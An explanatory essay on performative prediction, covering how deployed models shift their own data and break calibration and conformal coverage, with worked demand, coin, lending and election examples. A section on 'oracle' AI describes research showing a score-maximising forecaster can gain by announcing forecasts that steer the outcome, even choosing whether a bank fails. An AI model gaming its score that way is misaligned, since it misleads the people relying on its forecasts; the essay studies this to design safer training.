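# When deploying an AI system invalidates its own uncertainty estimates

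## What an uncertainty estimate promises and how people's reactions break it

An uncertainty estimate is the part of a prediction that indicates how wrong the prediction may be. It can be a probability, such as a 30% chance that a borrower defaults, or a range, such as 20 to 35 minutes for a drive. Developers of AI systems usually test these estimates before release on past cases with known outcomes. The test results apply to later cases only if those cases resemble the past ones, and releasing the system can change people's behavior so that they no longer do. Drivers crowd onto the road that a navigation system recommends. Loan applicants find out what raises their score and adjust accordingly. Ranges that contained the true outcome in nine out of ten past cases may then contain it much less often, even if the developers made no statistical mistakes.

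The worry that a forecast can affect the event it predicts is older than machine learning. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 counted such forecasts among the central problems of economic forecasting.

### Uncertainty, calibration and coverage

A prediction has two kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible ("aleatoric") uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which is why a person who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and additional relevant data would reduce it. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) divides epistemic uncertainty by its source. The model's form may be too simple to capture the truth. Training may systematically bias the fit. Another sample of data, or another random starting point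 for training, would have given a somewhat different model. Finally, the cases that arise in use may follow a different distribution from the training cases. People's reactions to a system create this last kind of uncertainty.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the borrowers given a 30% chance of default should default. Some systems output a range or list of possible outcomes, called a prediction set, instead of a single probability. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true outcome, so a 90% interval should have 90% coverage. Calibration and coverage are both defined by frequencies, so they depend on which cases one counts. For example, an interval can have 90% coverage among last year's applicants and 74% among this year's.

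### Split conformal prediction

Many methods arrive at a 90% interval by assuming something about the data, for instance that errors follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction assumes much less. It sizes prediction sets from a model's past errors on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in fitting the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out its simplest variant, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

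1. Divide the past cases into two halves and fit the model on one half only.
2. Run the model on the m held-out cases in the other half and record the size of each error, |outcome − prediction|.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate (0.1 for a 90% interval). Call that error q.
4. For a new case, report the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

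Suppose there are 99 held-out errors and the target is 90%, so q is the 90th smallest error. The new case's error brings the total to 100. If the new case is of the same sort as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives this intuition for the method. The new error therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the interval contains the outcome. This argument is the full proof except for the treatment of ties.

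The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because large errors make q large and the intervals wide enough to cover. It also holds for small samples. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) puts coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), so with a 90% target, 99 held-out cases give coverage between 90% and 91%. The guarantee is only "marginal", an average over all cases, so coverage of 95% for four in five applicants and 70% for the rest would satisfy it.

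The proof requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Cases from before and after a release are exchangeable only if neither the release nor anything else changed the distribution of cases in between.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) defines the coverage gap as the target coverage minus the actual coverage when the assumption fails. It proves that, for the generalised methods it introduces, a mild failure reduces coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a bound for data that change with the deployed model. Coverage can fall below its target by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new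 data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. A small reaction can therefore lower coverage only slightly, but we can't tell from the calibration data how large the reaction will be.

### Three reasons for a broken estimate

Coverage can collapse even when nobody reacts to the system. Outside drift, a change in the data that would have happened without the system, can cause this, and so can a move to a new population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluated models for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 97% on validation patients from the original data source but only 22% to 25% on patients from MIMIC, a hospital database. Two of the models still named a single diagnosis for nearly every MIMIC patient, so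 about three in four would have received a confident wrong answer. Both groups came from existing records, so the models could not have influenced them, and the drop came from differences between the populations.

A system's actions can also determine which data it gets back. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the approval rule determines which outcomes enter the records. Similarly, in molecular design, a model proposes the candidates that a laboratory then tests. Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss work by Clara Fannjiang and colleagues on that setting, which isolates the effect of selection because a molecule's properties do not change in response to a forecast. Only the mix of inputs changes, and a statistician who knows how it changed can reweight the held-out errors to match.

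When people react to a deployed system, their reactions can change the data, which is called a performative shift (Mahrous and Di Pietro also use the term endogenous distribution shift). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2020) opens with a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers may also spend money or effort to change the features the model uses so that they get a better decision, a behavior studied in strategic classification. Reweighting old cases does not always correct for performative shift, because the relation between inputs and outcomes can itself change and the old records contain nobody who was reacting to the new model.

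A developer can correct for a one-off outside drift by collecting fresh data and refitting the model. After a performative shift, people react to the refitted model too, so the fresh data are out of date on the day it is released.

### The distribution map and its equilibrium

Ordinary supervised learning assumes a single distribution of data and looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest expected loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution with a distribution map D, which gives the data D(θ) that would follow if model θ were deployed. They took the word "performative" from the social sciences and philosophy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to utterances such as "I apologize", which perform an act instead of describing one.

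The map covers selection by the system as well as reactions to it. It excludes drift from outside causes, because deploying the same model at two different times must give the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic version, the environment responds to every model as if it were the first one deployed. That poorly describes real applicants who have spent three years learning a lender's habits.

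Sensitivity, written L, bounds how far the data move per unit of change in the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must be carried to turn one distribution into the other. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation distance. The same situation has different values of L under the two measures, so a value from one paper cannot be used directly in a theorem from another.

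Suppose the developer retrains repeatedly, each time fitting the best model to the data that the previous deployment produced and then deploying it. A performative equilibrium is a state in which the deployed model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a unique equilibrium if the loss is well behaved and L is smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β how fast its slope can change. Each round then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most Lβ/γ.

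If there is no limit on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast, there may be no equilibrium. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and it is wrong every time.

### A worked example

Suppose a company publishes a forecast θ of demand for a product, and talk of high demand makes more people buy. Demand is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 2 + 0.5θ, so each unit of forecast adds half a unit to average demand. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic use the same family of models to illustrate retraining, and Mahrous and Di Pietro use it in their simulations. This example only illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence of how strongly real people react.

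The company collects its data while the forecast is 0. Average demand is 2, so the best forecast is 2. Nine in ten errors are smaller than 1.645, so split conformal prediction with plenty of data gives the interval 2 ± 1.645, or 0.355 to 3.645. This interval is correct for the conditions under which the company collected the data.

Then the company publishes the forecast of 2, and average demand rises to 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The upper end of the interval is now only 0.645 above the mean, and the lower end is 2.645 below it. A normal outcome falls between those limits about 74% of the time. The misses have also become lopsided. By design 5% of outcomes should fall above the interval and 5% below. After publication 26% fall above it and 0.4% below. The coverage gap is 16 percentage points. (The bound of Mahrous and Di Pietro allows for worse: the total variation distance between the two normal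 distributions is 0.38, which guarantees coverage of no more than 52%.)

If the company now retrains on the new outcomes alone, with enough of them that sampling noise does not matter, the figures develop like this:

| Stage | Published forecast | Mean outcome that follows | Error of the forecast | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2 | 3 | 1 | 74% |
| First retraining | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 86% |
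| Second retraining | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 89% |
| Third retraining | 3.75 | 3.875 | 0.125 | 89.7% |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

The error halves each time, as the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues predicts, because L is 0.5 in earth mover's distance and β equals γ for squared loss. (In total variation distance, L is about 0.2 for the same example.) The equilibrium forecast is 4, twice the forecast based on the original data. If a company misjudges baseline demand by 0.1, feedback doubles the mistake and the equilibrium is off by 0.2. This doubling is why strong feedback requires larger samples.

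The size of the error after retraining depends on which data the company uses and how strongly demand responds to the forecast. If the company pools old and new outcomes in equal numbers when it first retrains, as a team that values large datasets might, the forecast becomes 2.5 and its error is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If each unit of forecast adds 1.5 units of demand, the forecasts go from 2 to 5 to 9.5 and keep rising, and the error grows by half with each retraining.

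### Equilibrium and lowest loss

In the demand example, the equilibrium forecast also has the lowest loss after deployment. The expected squared error of a forecast θ on the data it produces is 1 + (2 − 0.5θ)², which is smallest at θ = 4. The equilibrium forecast and the lowest-loss forecast can differ in other cases, such as Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

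In a numerical version of their coin example, the outcome occurs with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ in one group of cases, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ (a second group is the mirror image). At the equilibrium, θ = 0.25, the model forecasts 75% and the outcome then occurs 75% of the time. Squared loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the model forecasts 83% and the outcome occurs about 77% of the time. The loss there is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the more extreme forecast makes people more predictable by pushing the outcome closer to certainty. The model with the lowest loss after deployment is therefore miscalibrated and overstates probabilities.

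Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic extend the coin example by removing the coin's built-in bias, so that only the forecast moves it. The equilibrium is then a forecast of 50% for everybody, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. If the reaction is strong enough, this equilibrium has the highest loss of any available model. Perdomo and colleagues prove, however, that the equilibrium and the optimum are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. For uncertainty estimates, the equilibrium is still the more natural target, because there the stated probabilities can match the outcomes that follow from stating them. It is also easier to verify. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that an equilibrium can be recognised by refitting a single model on the data it produced, whereas certifying an optimum requires comparing the model with every other model on the data each of those would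 have produced.

### Why the original data do not reveal the problem

Suppose the company had 10,000 cases before release. The standard error of the estimated mean, the usual measure of how far off an average may be by chance, is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The actual error after publication is 1, a hundred times larger. With a million cases, the standard error would fall to 0.001, but the actual error would still be 1, because the extra data only improve the estimate of what the mean is when the forecast is 0.

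An ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, does no better. If all the members are trained on the same 10,000 cases and minimise squared error, they arrive at the same average and do not disagree. If each is trained on a different resample of the cases, they differ by about 0.01. Jiménez and colleagues found that, even where nothing had shifted, a ten-member ensemble understated how much the fitted models varied, compared with a benchmark built from 20 freshly drawn datasets and 10 training runs on each. They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply to *Position*, argues that such models can be trustworthy locally, provided they are "epistemically calibrated". Even if that is right, outcomes from before the release cannot show that the condition holds for people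 who are reacting to the release.

A Bayesian analysis can fail in two ways. The simple version estimates a fixed mean, reports a posterior distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and widens the interval from 1.645 to about 1.6451 on either side. A more careful analyst suspects a reaction and writes the mean as a + bθ, with b unknown. But every case in the data has θ = 0, so the data are equally probable whatever the value of b, and the posterior for b is identical to the prior however many cases there are. If the analyst's prior for b is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for a published forecast of 2 becomes 2 ± 2.33 and covers about 91% of outcomes. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, coverage is back to 74%. Coverage therefore depends on the analyst's guess about how people will react.

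Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general result of this form. In the paper's main construction, a hidden bit determines the labels in one region of the input space but has no influence in a second region, where all the training data come from. By the field's standard measure, the uncertainty about a label in the first region is entirely epistemic. No amount of training data reduces it, but a single observation from the first region removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where further data may come from. In the demand example, the reaction strength b corresponds to the hidden bit, and a published forecast corresponds to the first region. Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In the experiments, the disagreement fell by three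 orders of magnitude.

The word "relevant" is therefore essential to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, and even a modest amount of relevant data helps a lot. In a noisy version of the construction, Young lets a small share of the data come from the informative region. The uncertainty then declines as the sample grows, but n cases barely reduce it unless that share is at least about one in n. For the company, 100 outcomes recorded after publication would give a standard error of 0.1, making the discrepancy ten standard errors.

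## Public forecasts that change the event they forecast

A forecast can influence an outcome and still be right. In the demand example, if the company publishes a forecast of 4, average demand will then be 4. Morgenstern doubted that economic forecasters could achieve this. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his 1928 argument that publishing a forecast with authority and reach changes economic activity, which invalidates the forecast. He thought this problem applied to predictions about society in general and that statistics alone could not remove it.

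### The fixed-point argument of 1954

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper on elections by Herbert Simon both gave a formal reply. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones. Let p be a public forecast of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's vote share, and let R(p) be the result after p is published. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p.

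The result R(p) cannot be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1, so R(p) − p starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If R is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must be zero at some p, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once. Continuity is an idealisation, since votes come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate a forecast right to within a few votes is good enough.

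More than one forecast may be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a run R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), then forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper prints 10% and probably fail if it prints 90%, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

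To find a correct forecast in this way, the forecaster has to know R, but as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, R depends on how far people believe the forecast. A forecaster whom half the public believes therefore needs a different number from one whom everybody believes, and may never learn what it is. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. A correct public forecast is then possible without knowing R if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If nearly everyone imitates everyone else, as in a bank run, the obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

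Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast is less certain to exist than the simple argument suggests. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that at least one correct prediction "conceptually" exists in most self-defeating cases.

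Research on real voters suggests the direction of R, but not its shape. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls (a bandwagon effect). It found no sympathy vote for losing parties. Pons and Tricaud studied 22,557 French elections and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, found that candidate rankings contribute to both a bandwagon effect and strategic voting. However, polls and rankings are not probability forecasts, and *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* described even the literature on polls as surprisingly limited.

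### When the response jumps

R is not continuous when decision-makers act on a threshold, as they often do. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a student gets help.

If an event's probability depends on the published forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose an event becomes 90% likely whenever the published forecast is below 50%, and 10% likely otherwise. Only 10% and 90% could be correct, because the event never has any other probability. But publishing 10% makes the event 90% likely, and publishing 90% makes it 10% likely.

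The forecaster can try randomising by tossing a fair coin each time and publishing 49% on heads and 51% on tails. The event happens 90% of the time after a 49% forecast and 10% of the time after a 51% forecast, so the average forecast and the event's overall frequency are both 50%. But each forecast is 41 percentage points away from how often the event happens after it. Anyone who knows the pattern can bet on the event after 49% and against it after 51%, and win nine times in ten. An auditor who checks calibration by grouping all forecasts between 45% and 55% will not detect the error.

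### Calibration under any reaction

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve calibration of roughly this kind, however people react. His definition uses a set of tests, each a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the announced forecast p. Forecasts pass a test if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. With the constant test c = 1, the average forecast only has to be close to the average outcome. Tests that single out a group of people or a range of forecasts are more demanding.

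The forecaster does not need to know R in advance. An online algorithm publishes a forecasting rule, records an outcome, adjusts the rule and repeats. Researchers already had algorithms of this type that pass the tests even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the most damaging outcome. People reacting to forecasts cannot cause more damage than that opponent, so the algorithms pass the tests for them too. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new case.

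This takes a lot of data, all of it collected after publication. For k tests, each continuous in p, and n published forecasts, the error on every test is at most √(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.21 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.021 after a million.

The theorem requires bounded outcomes and a reaction that stays the same over time. It also requires that forecasts change people's outcomes but not their features, so it doesn't cover a loan applicant who edits her application. It does not require R to be continuous. K29, the algorithm Perdomo uses as his illustration, relies on continuous tests instead. It adds up its past errors, weighted by how similar each past case and forecast is to the present one, and searches for a forecast that makes the sum zero. The search works because the weights vary continuously with the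 forecast. The 1954 argument used continuity in the same way, but applied it to the public's behavior rather than the forecaster's record of errors.

That is also why the coin-tossing forecaster can pass. With forecasts of 49% and 51%, the average of c(p) × (y − p) is 0.205 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)). The size of this average is only 0.004 for the smooth test c(p) = p, but it is 0.41 for a test that jumps from +1 to −1 at 50%, which is large enough to reveal the problem.

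### Calibrated probabilities and informative sets

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's coin example showed that calibrated forecasts can be useless, and this is true even of forecasts that pass all the continuous tests. In an example of Perdomo's, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who mixes two values very close to 50% can come as close as desired to passing every continuous test. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared loss is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast's would be. Announcing 0 would have made the event 1% likely, with a loss of 0.01.

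Suppose the forecaster must report prediction sets with 90% coverage. For a yes-or-no event, the informative sets are {yes} and {no}. At a calibrated probability of 50%, each would have only 50% coverage, so the forecaster must report {yes, no}, which always contains the outcome and gives no information. If the forecast had been 0, the set {no} would have had 99% coverage. Calibration therefore does not determine whether a set will be informative, because the forecast itself affects how predictable the event is.

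In the earlier jump example, {yes} would have 90% coverage after an announcement of 49%, but only if {yes} itself is not published. If people treat a published {yes} as a forecast above 50%, the event happens 10% of the time and coverage drops to 10%. Publishing {no} fails in the same way. With feedback this strong, only the uninformative set {yes, no} achieves its stated coverage once published.

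### Why a good score can require a wrong forecast

All this assumes a forecaster who is trying to be right. In practice, people often pay experts or train AI models according to a score. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error or the logarithmic score that developers use to train large language models, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This holds only if the report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that can affect the outcome. They have in mind "oracle" AI, a proposed safe design that makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own.

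Suppose an event has probability 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected squared error of announcing p is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

This is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster scores best by saying the event will not happen, even though it then happens 20% of the time.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain the gain by splitting the expected loss into two terms. If p is the forecast and q is the event's actual probability, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the event's irreducible uncertainty. The forecast of 0.4 has no error, but the uncertainty is 0.24. The forecast of 0 has an error of 0.04 but lowers the uncertainty to 0.16, for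 a total loss of 0.20.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are responses with exactly one self-consistent forecast where some other forecast scores better. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0. This happens because, for a small step away from a self-consistent forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the step, while the change in the event's predictability is proportional to the step itself and is therefore larger.

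They also simulated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and got results for 948 of them. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed it averaged 0.10. How far off real forecasters would be depends on how real people respond, which the simulations don't measure.

### Remedies and their limits

If an event has two outcomes and the slope of the response has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct scoring rules whose best-scoring reports are as accurate as desired. However, these rules penalize errors in some ranges far more heavily than in others. With a slope of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.7 percentage points, a small misreport near two-thirds is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. Halving the tolerance raises the factor to about 130,000. They prove that every rule with such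 a guarantee has exponentially uneven penalties. Paying a human expert on that scale would be hard, and an AI model trained this way might predict badly near one half. Such a rule also favors the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent forecasts, so in the bank example it rewards either the forecast that saves the bank or the one that makes it fail. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

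Another option is to retrain repeatedly, fitting each forecast to the frequency that followed the last one. This gives no reward for influencing the event. In the example above, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches the performative equilibrium at 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a version for gradient-based training in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, prediction markets also come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little weight.

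In the jump example, retraining never settles on a forecast. In the bank example, it settles at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above, so the first forecast determines what happens to the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues still think retraining may be safer than score maximisation, because the system isn't selecting among the equilibria to serve some goal.

Forecasters can also predict the outcome separately for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing prevents those cases, so no single forecast is right. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever they decide. This requires that the forecast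 affect the outcome only through the decision, which seems plausible for a lockdown but much less so for a forecast that millions of people act on individually. Another problem is that nobody can score the forecast for a decision that policymakers did not take. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Othman and Sandholm's result that experts may then gain by misreporting, and Chen and colleagues' proposal that decision-makers randomise their decisions to prevent it.

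### How far optimisation moves the outcome

Tsoy and colleagues calculate what happens to the event itself when a forecaster who knows the response minimises loss after deployment. For positive feedback, they make the event's frequency a weighted average of the forecast, with weight α, and the frequency that would occur without any influence. The example with probability 0.2 + 0.5p corresponds to α = 0.5 and an uninfluenced frequency of 40%. Their formulas give these results for weaker feedback:

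| Weight of the forecast (α) | Best-scoring forecast | Frequency that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 37.8% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% |

In every row, a forecast of 40% would have been exactly right, so a forecaster who ignored feedback and published the old average would be more honest than one who modelled the feedback. The improvement in score from modelling it can be tiny. At α = 0.3, the forecaster understates the frequency by about five points to reduce the expected loss from 0.240 to 0.238.

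If the uninfluenced frequency is above 50%, the bias is upward. In an example from Tsoy and colleagues, a company estimates how often its drug works, and a placebo effect makes optimistic estimates partly self-fulfilling. The best-scoring estimate exaggerates the drug's efficacy. Patients benefit from the stronger placebo effect, but doctors may find it harder to identify the best drug on the market. With negative feedback, as in traffic, the comparison reverses for a single release, and the forecaster who ignores the reaction has the larger bias. These results are for linear responses, and it is unclear how well they carry over to strong non-linear reactions.

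In the demand example, the best-scoring forecast is unbiased because demand has the same variance whatever the forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that, under squared error, the best forecast for guiding a policymaker is also unbiased if the forecaster knows how the policymaker will react. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased. Suppose each unit of forecast adds 0.5 units of demand on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between occasions. A higher forecast then makes demand more variable, and the expected squared error becomes 1 + (2 − 0.5θ)² + 0.04θ². The best-scoring forecast falls from 4 to about 3.45, and average demand is then about 3.72.

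## Scoring rules that applicants learn to satisfy

People also change the inputs to a prediction when money depends on those inputs, and Perdomo's guarantee of calibration does not cover this. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% on a later survey, to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a welfare program, and the manipulation that followed corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

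### A cut-off and the people just below it

Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard model of such behavior in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution announces a rule h that accepts people (h = 1) or rejects them (h = 0) according to their features x. Acceptance is worth δ to each person, and changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). Each person picks the x′ that maximises δ·h(x′) − c(x, x′). A person whom the rule would reject therefore finds the least costly change that would gain acceptance, and makes it if it costs less than δ.

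Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how regularly money comes into their accounts. Scores are spread evenly, and the percentage of applicants who repay equals the score, so 60% of those who score 60 repay. The lender approves scores of 60 or more. Approval is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 in time and effort. Everyone between 50 and 60 then moves to exactly 60. An applicant at 49 would have to spend $110 to reach 60, so she stays at 49.

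If the extra points don't improve anyone's finances, only 55% of the people who moved to 60 repay, although the model predicts 60%. Repayment among all approved applicants falls from 80% to 75%. The probabilities are still right for everyone else, so all of the error is at the cut-off, where the lender's decision is closest.

The lender could raise the cut-off to 70. Applicants between 60 and 70 would then raise their scores to meet it, and the lender would approve exactly the people it originally wanted to approve. But those applicants would now spend an average of $50 each to get a loan they could previously have got without spending anything.

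Raising the cut-off works only because everyone in the example is equally good at gaming. If half the applicants can add 20 points and the other half none, any cut-off that admits an honest applicant also admits a gamer whose real score is up to 20 points lower. More generally, Hardt and colleagues showed that without assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large problems.

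### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who has a friend pass money through her account raises her score but not her chance of repaying, which is gaming. An applicant who finds steadier work may raise both, which is improvement. If steady income causes repayment, the people who move up to a score of 60 repay 60% of the time, and the lender's probabilities stay calibrated. Prediction sets may still miss their coverage target because more applicants now score 60, but the lender can correct for that by reweighting the held-out errors.

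In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when a lender should use only features that cause repayment. In their model, repayment depends on causal features, such as income, and on a hidden factor, such as social background. The hidden factor also influences "spurious" features, such as education, which may predict repayment without causing it.

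Góis and colleagues start with outcomes that involve no randomness. Suppose applicants repay if their income plus help from their family comes to at least 50, and the help, which the lender cannot see, is either 0 or 10. Repayment is then ambiguous for incomes between 40 and 50. If the lender approves incomes of 50 or more and applicants can raise their incomes by 10, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 50 and then repays with or without help. Everyone still below the cut-off would have defaulted. The lender makes no errors, and would still make none if applicants could add 20 or 30. If they can add only 5, the lender wrongly rejects someone with an income of 42 whose family gives 10. Góis and colleagues prove a version of this for many features. A rule that also rewards education loses the benefit, because applicants can spend their effort on a diploma that gets them approved without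 helping them repay.

When outcomes are partly random, some error is unavoidable. Góis and colleagues fit models to data from before the release and evaluate their probabilities, using the logarithmic score, after applicants have reacted. The best model that uses only the causal features is still the best such model afterwards, so its loss has an upper limit. A model that uses all the features has no such limit, because applicants can change the spurious ones until the old association is badly misleading. Restricting a model to causal features therefore limits its loss but gives up the information that spurious features carry about the hidden factor.

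I expect this stability to be fragile in lending, because in their causal diagram the hidden factor does not influence the causal features.

If social background also affects income, people who have just raised their income may repay less often than people who always earned that much, which would make the probabilities wrong again. The paper's tests mostly use simulated data. In the simulations, the best rule gave the spurious feature less weight as applicants' budgets for changing their features grew, and eventually gave it none. When budgets were larger than the developer had planned for, rules that used the spurious feature made more errors, while the causal rule stayed accurate.

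Applicants may also gain from a lender who anticipates how they will respond. Smitha Milli and colleagues found earlier that such a lender leaves applicants worse off if their features have no effect on the outcome, as with the applicants who had to spend $50 each. Góis and colleagues find the same for applicants who care only about getting the loan. But a borrower who defaults may lose her home. If that loss is large enough, applicants as a group can benefit from a stricter rule, which leads some applicants to become reliable borrowers instead of gaming the score and keeps others out of debts they could not repay.

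All this requires knowing which features are causal. Björkegren and colleagues object that restricting a model to features with a theoretical link to the outcome amounts to assuming that the other features take no effort or money to manipulate, when most behaviors take some. The objection is weaker for features that cause the outcome, since a lender should be glad when applicants improve those.

### Prediction sets that allow for gaming

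A developer who expects gaming can also keep the model and enlarge its prediction sets. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, do this by changing one step of split conformal prediction:

1. List the plausible reactions. Each is a function that turns a person's original features into altered ones, and the list includes doing nothing.
2. Apply every reaction to every held-out case, leave the true outcome as it was, and compute the model's error each time. Keep the largest error for each case.
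3. Pick the error threshold q from these worst errors by the same rule as in the ordinary method.
4. For a new person, start from the features she presents and include every outcome whose error would be no larger than q.

If the cases were exchangeable before anyone reacted, their worst errors are exchangeable too, so the earlier argument about ranks still applies. With a 90% target, the set has at least a 90% probability of containing the outcome under all the listed reactions at once.

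Suppose a model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the list has two reactions: doing nothing, and inflating the prediction by 1. The ordinary interval of ±1.645 covers 90% of honest people but, as in the demand example, only 74% of those who inflate. The new method widens it to about ±2.34, which covers 98% of honest people and 91% of inflaters. The extra width is needed because the developer doesn't know who will inflate. If the developer knew that everybody inflates by exactly 1, subtracting 1 from each prediction would restore 90% coverage without widening the interval.

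To build the list, developers can compute the change that maximises a person's benefit minus cost, then raise the cost to generate milder reactions. They can instead run a random search, in which a simulated person tries several small changes, keeps the most helpful one and repeats this for a set number of steps. Csillag and colleagues also suggest using language models to simulate people.

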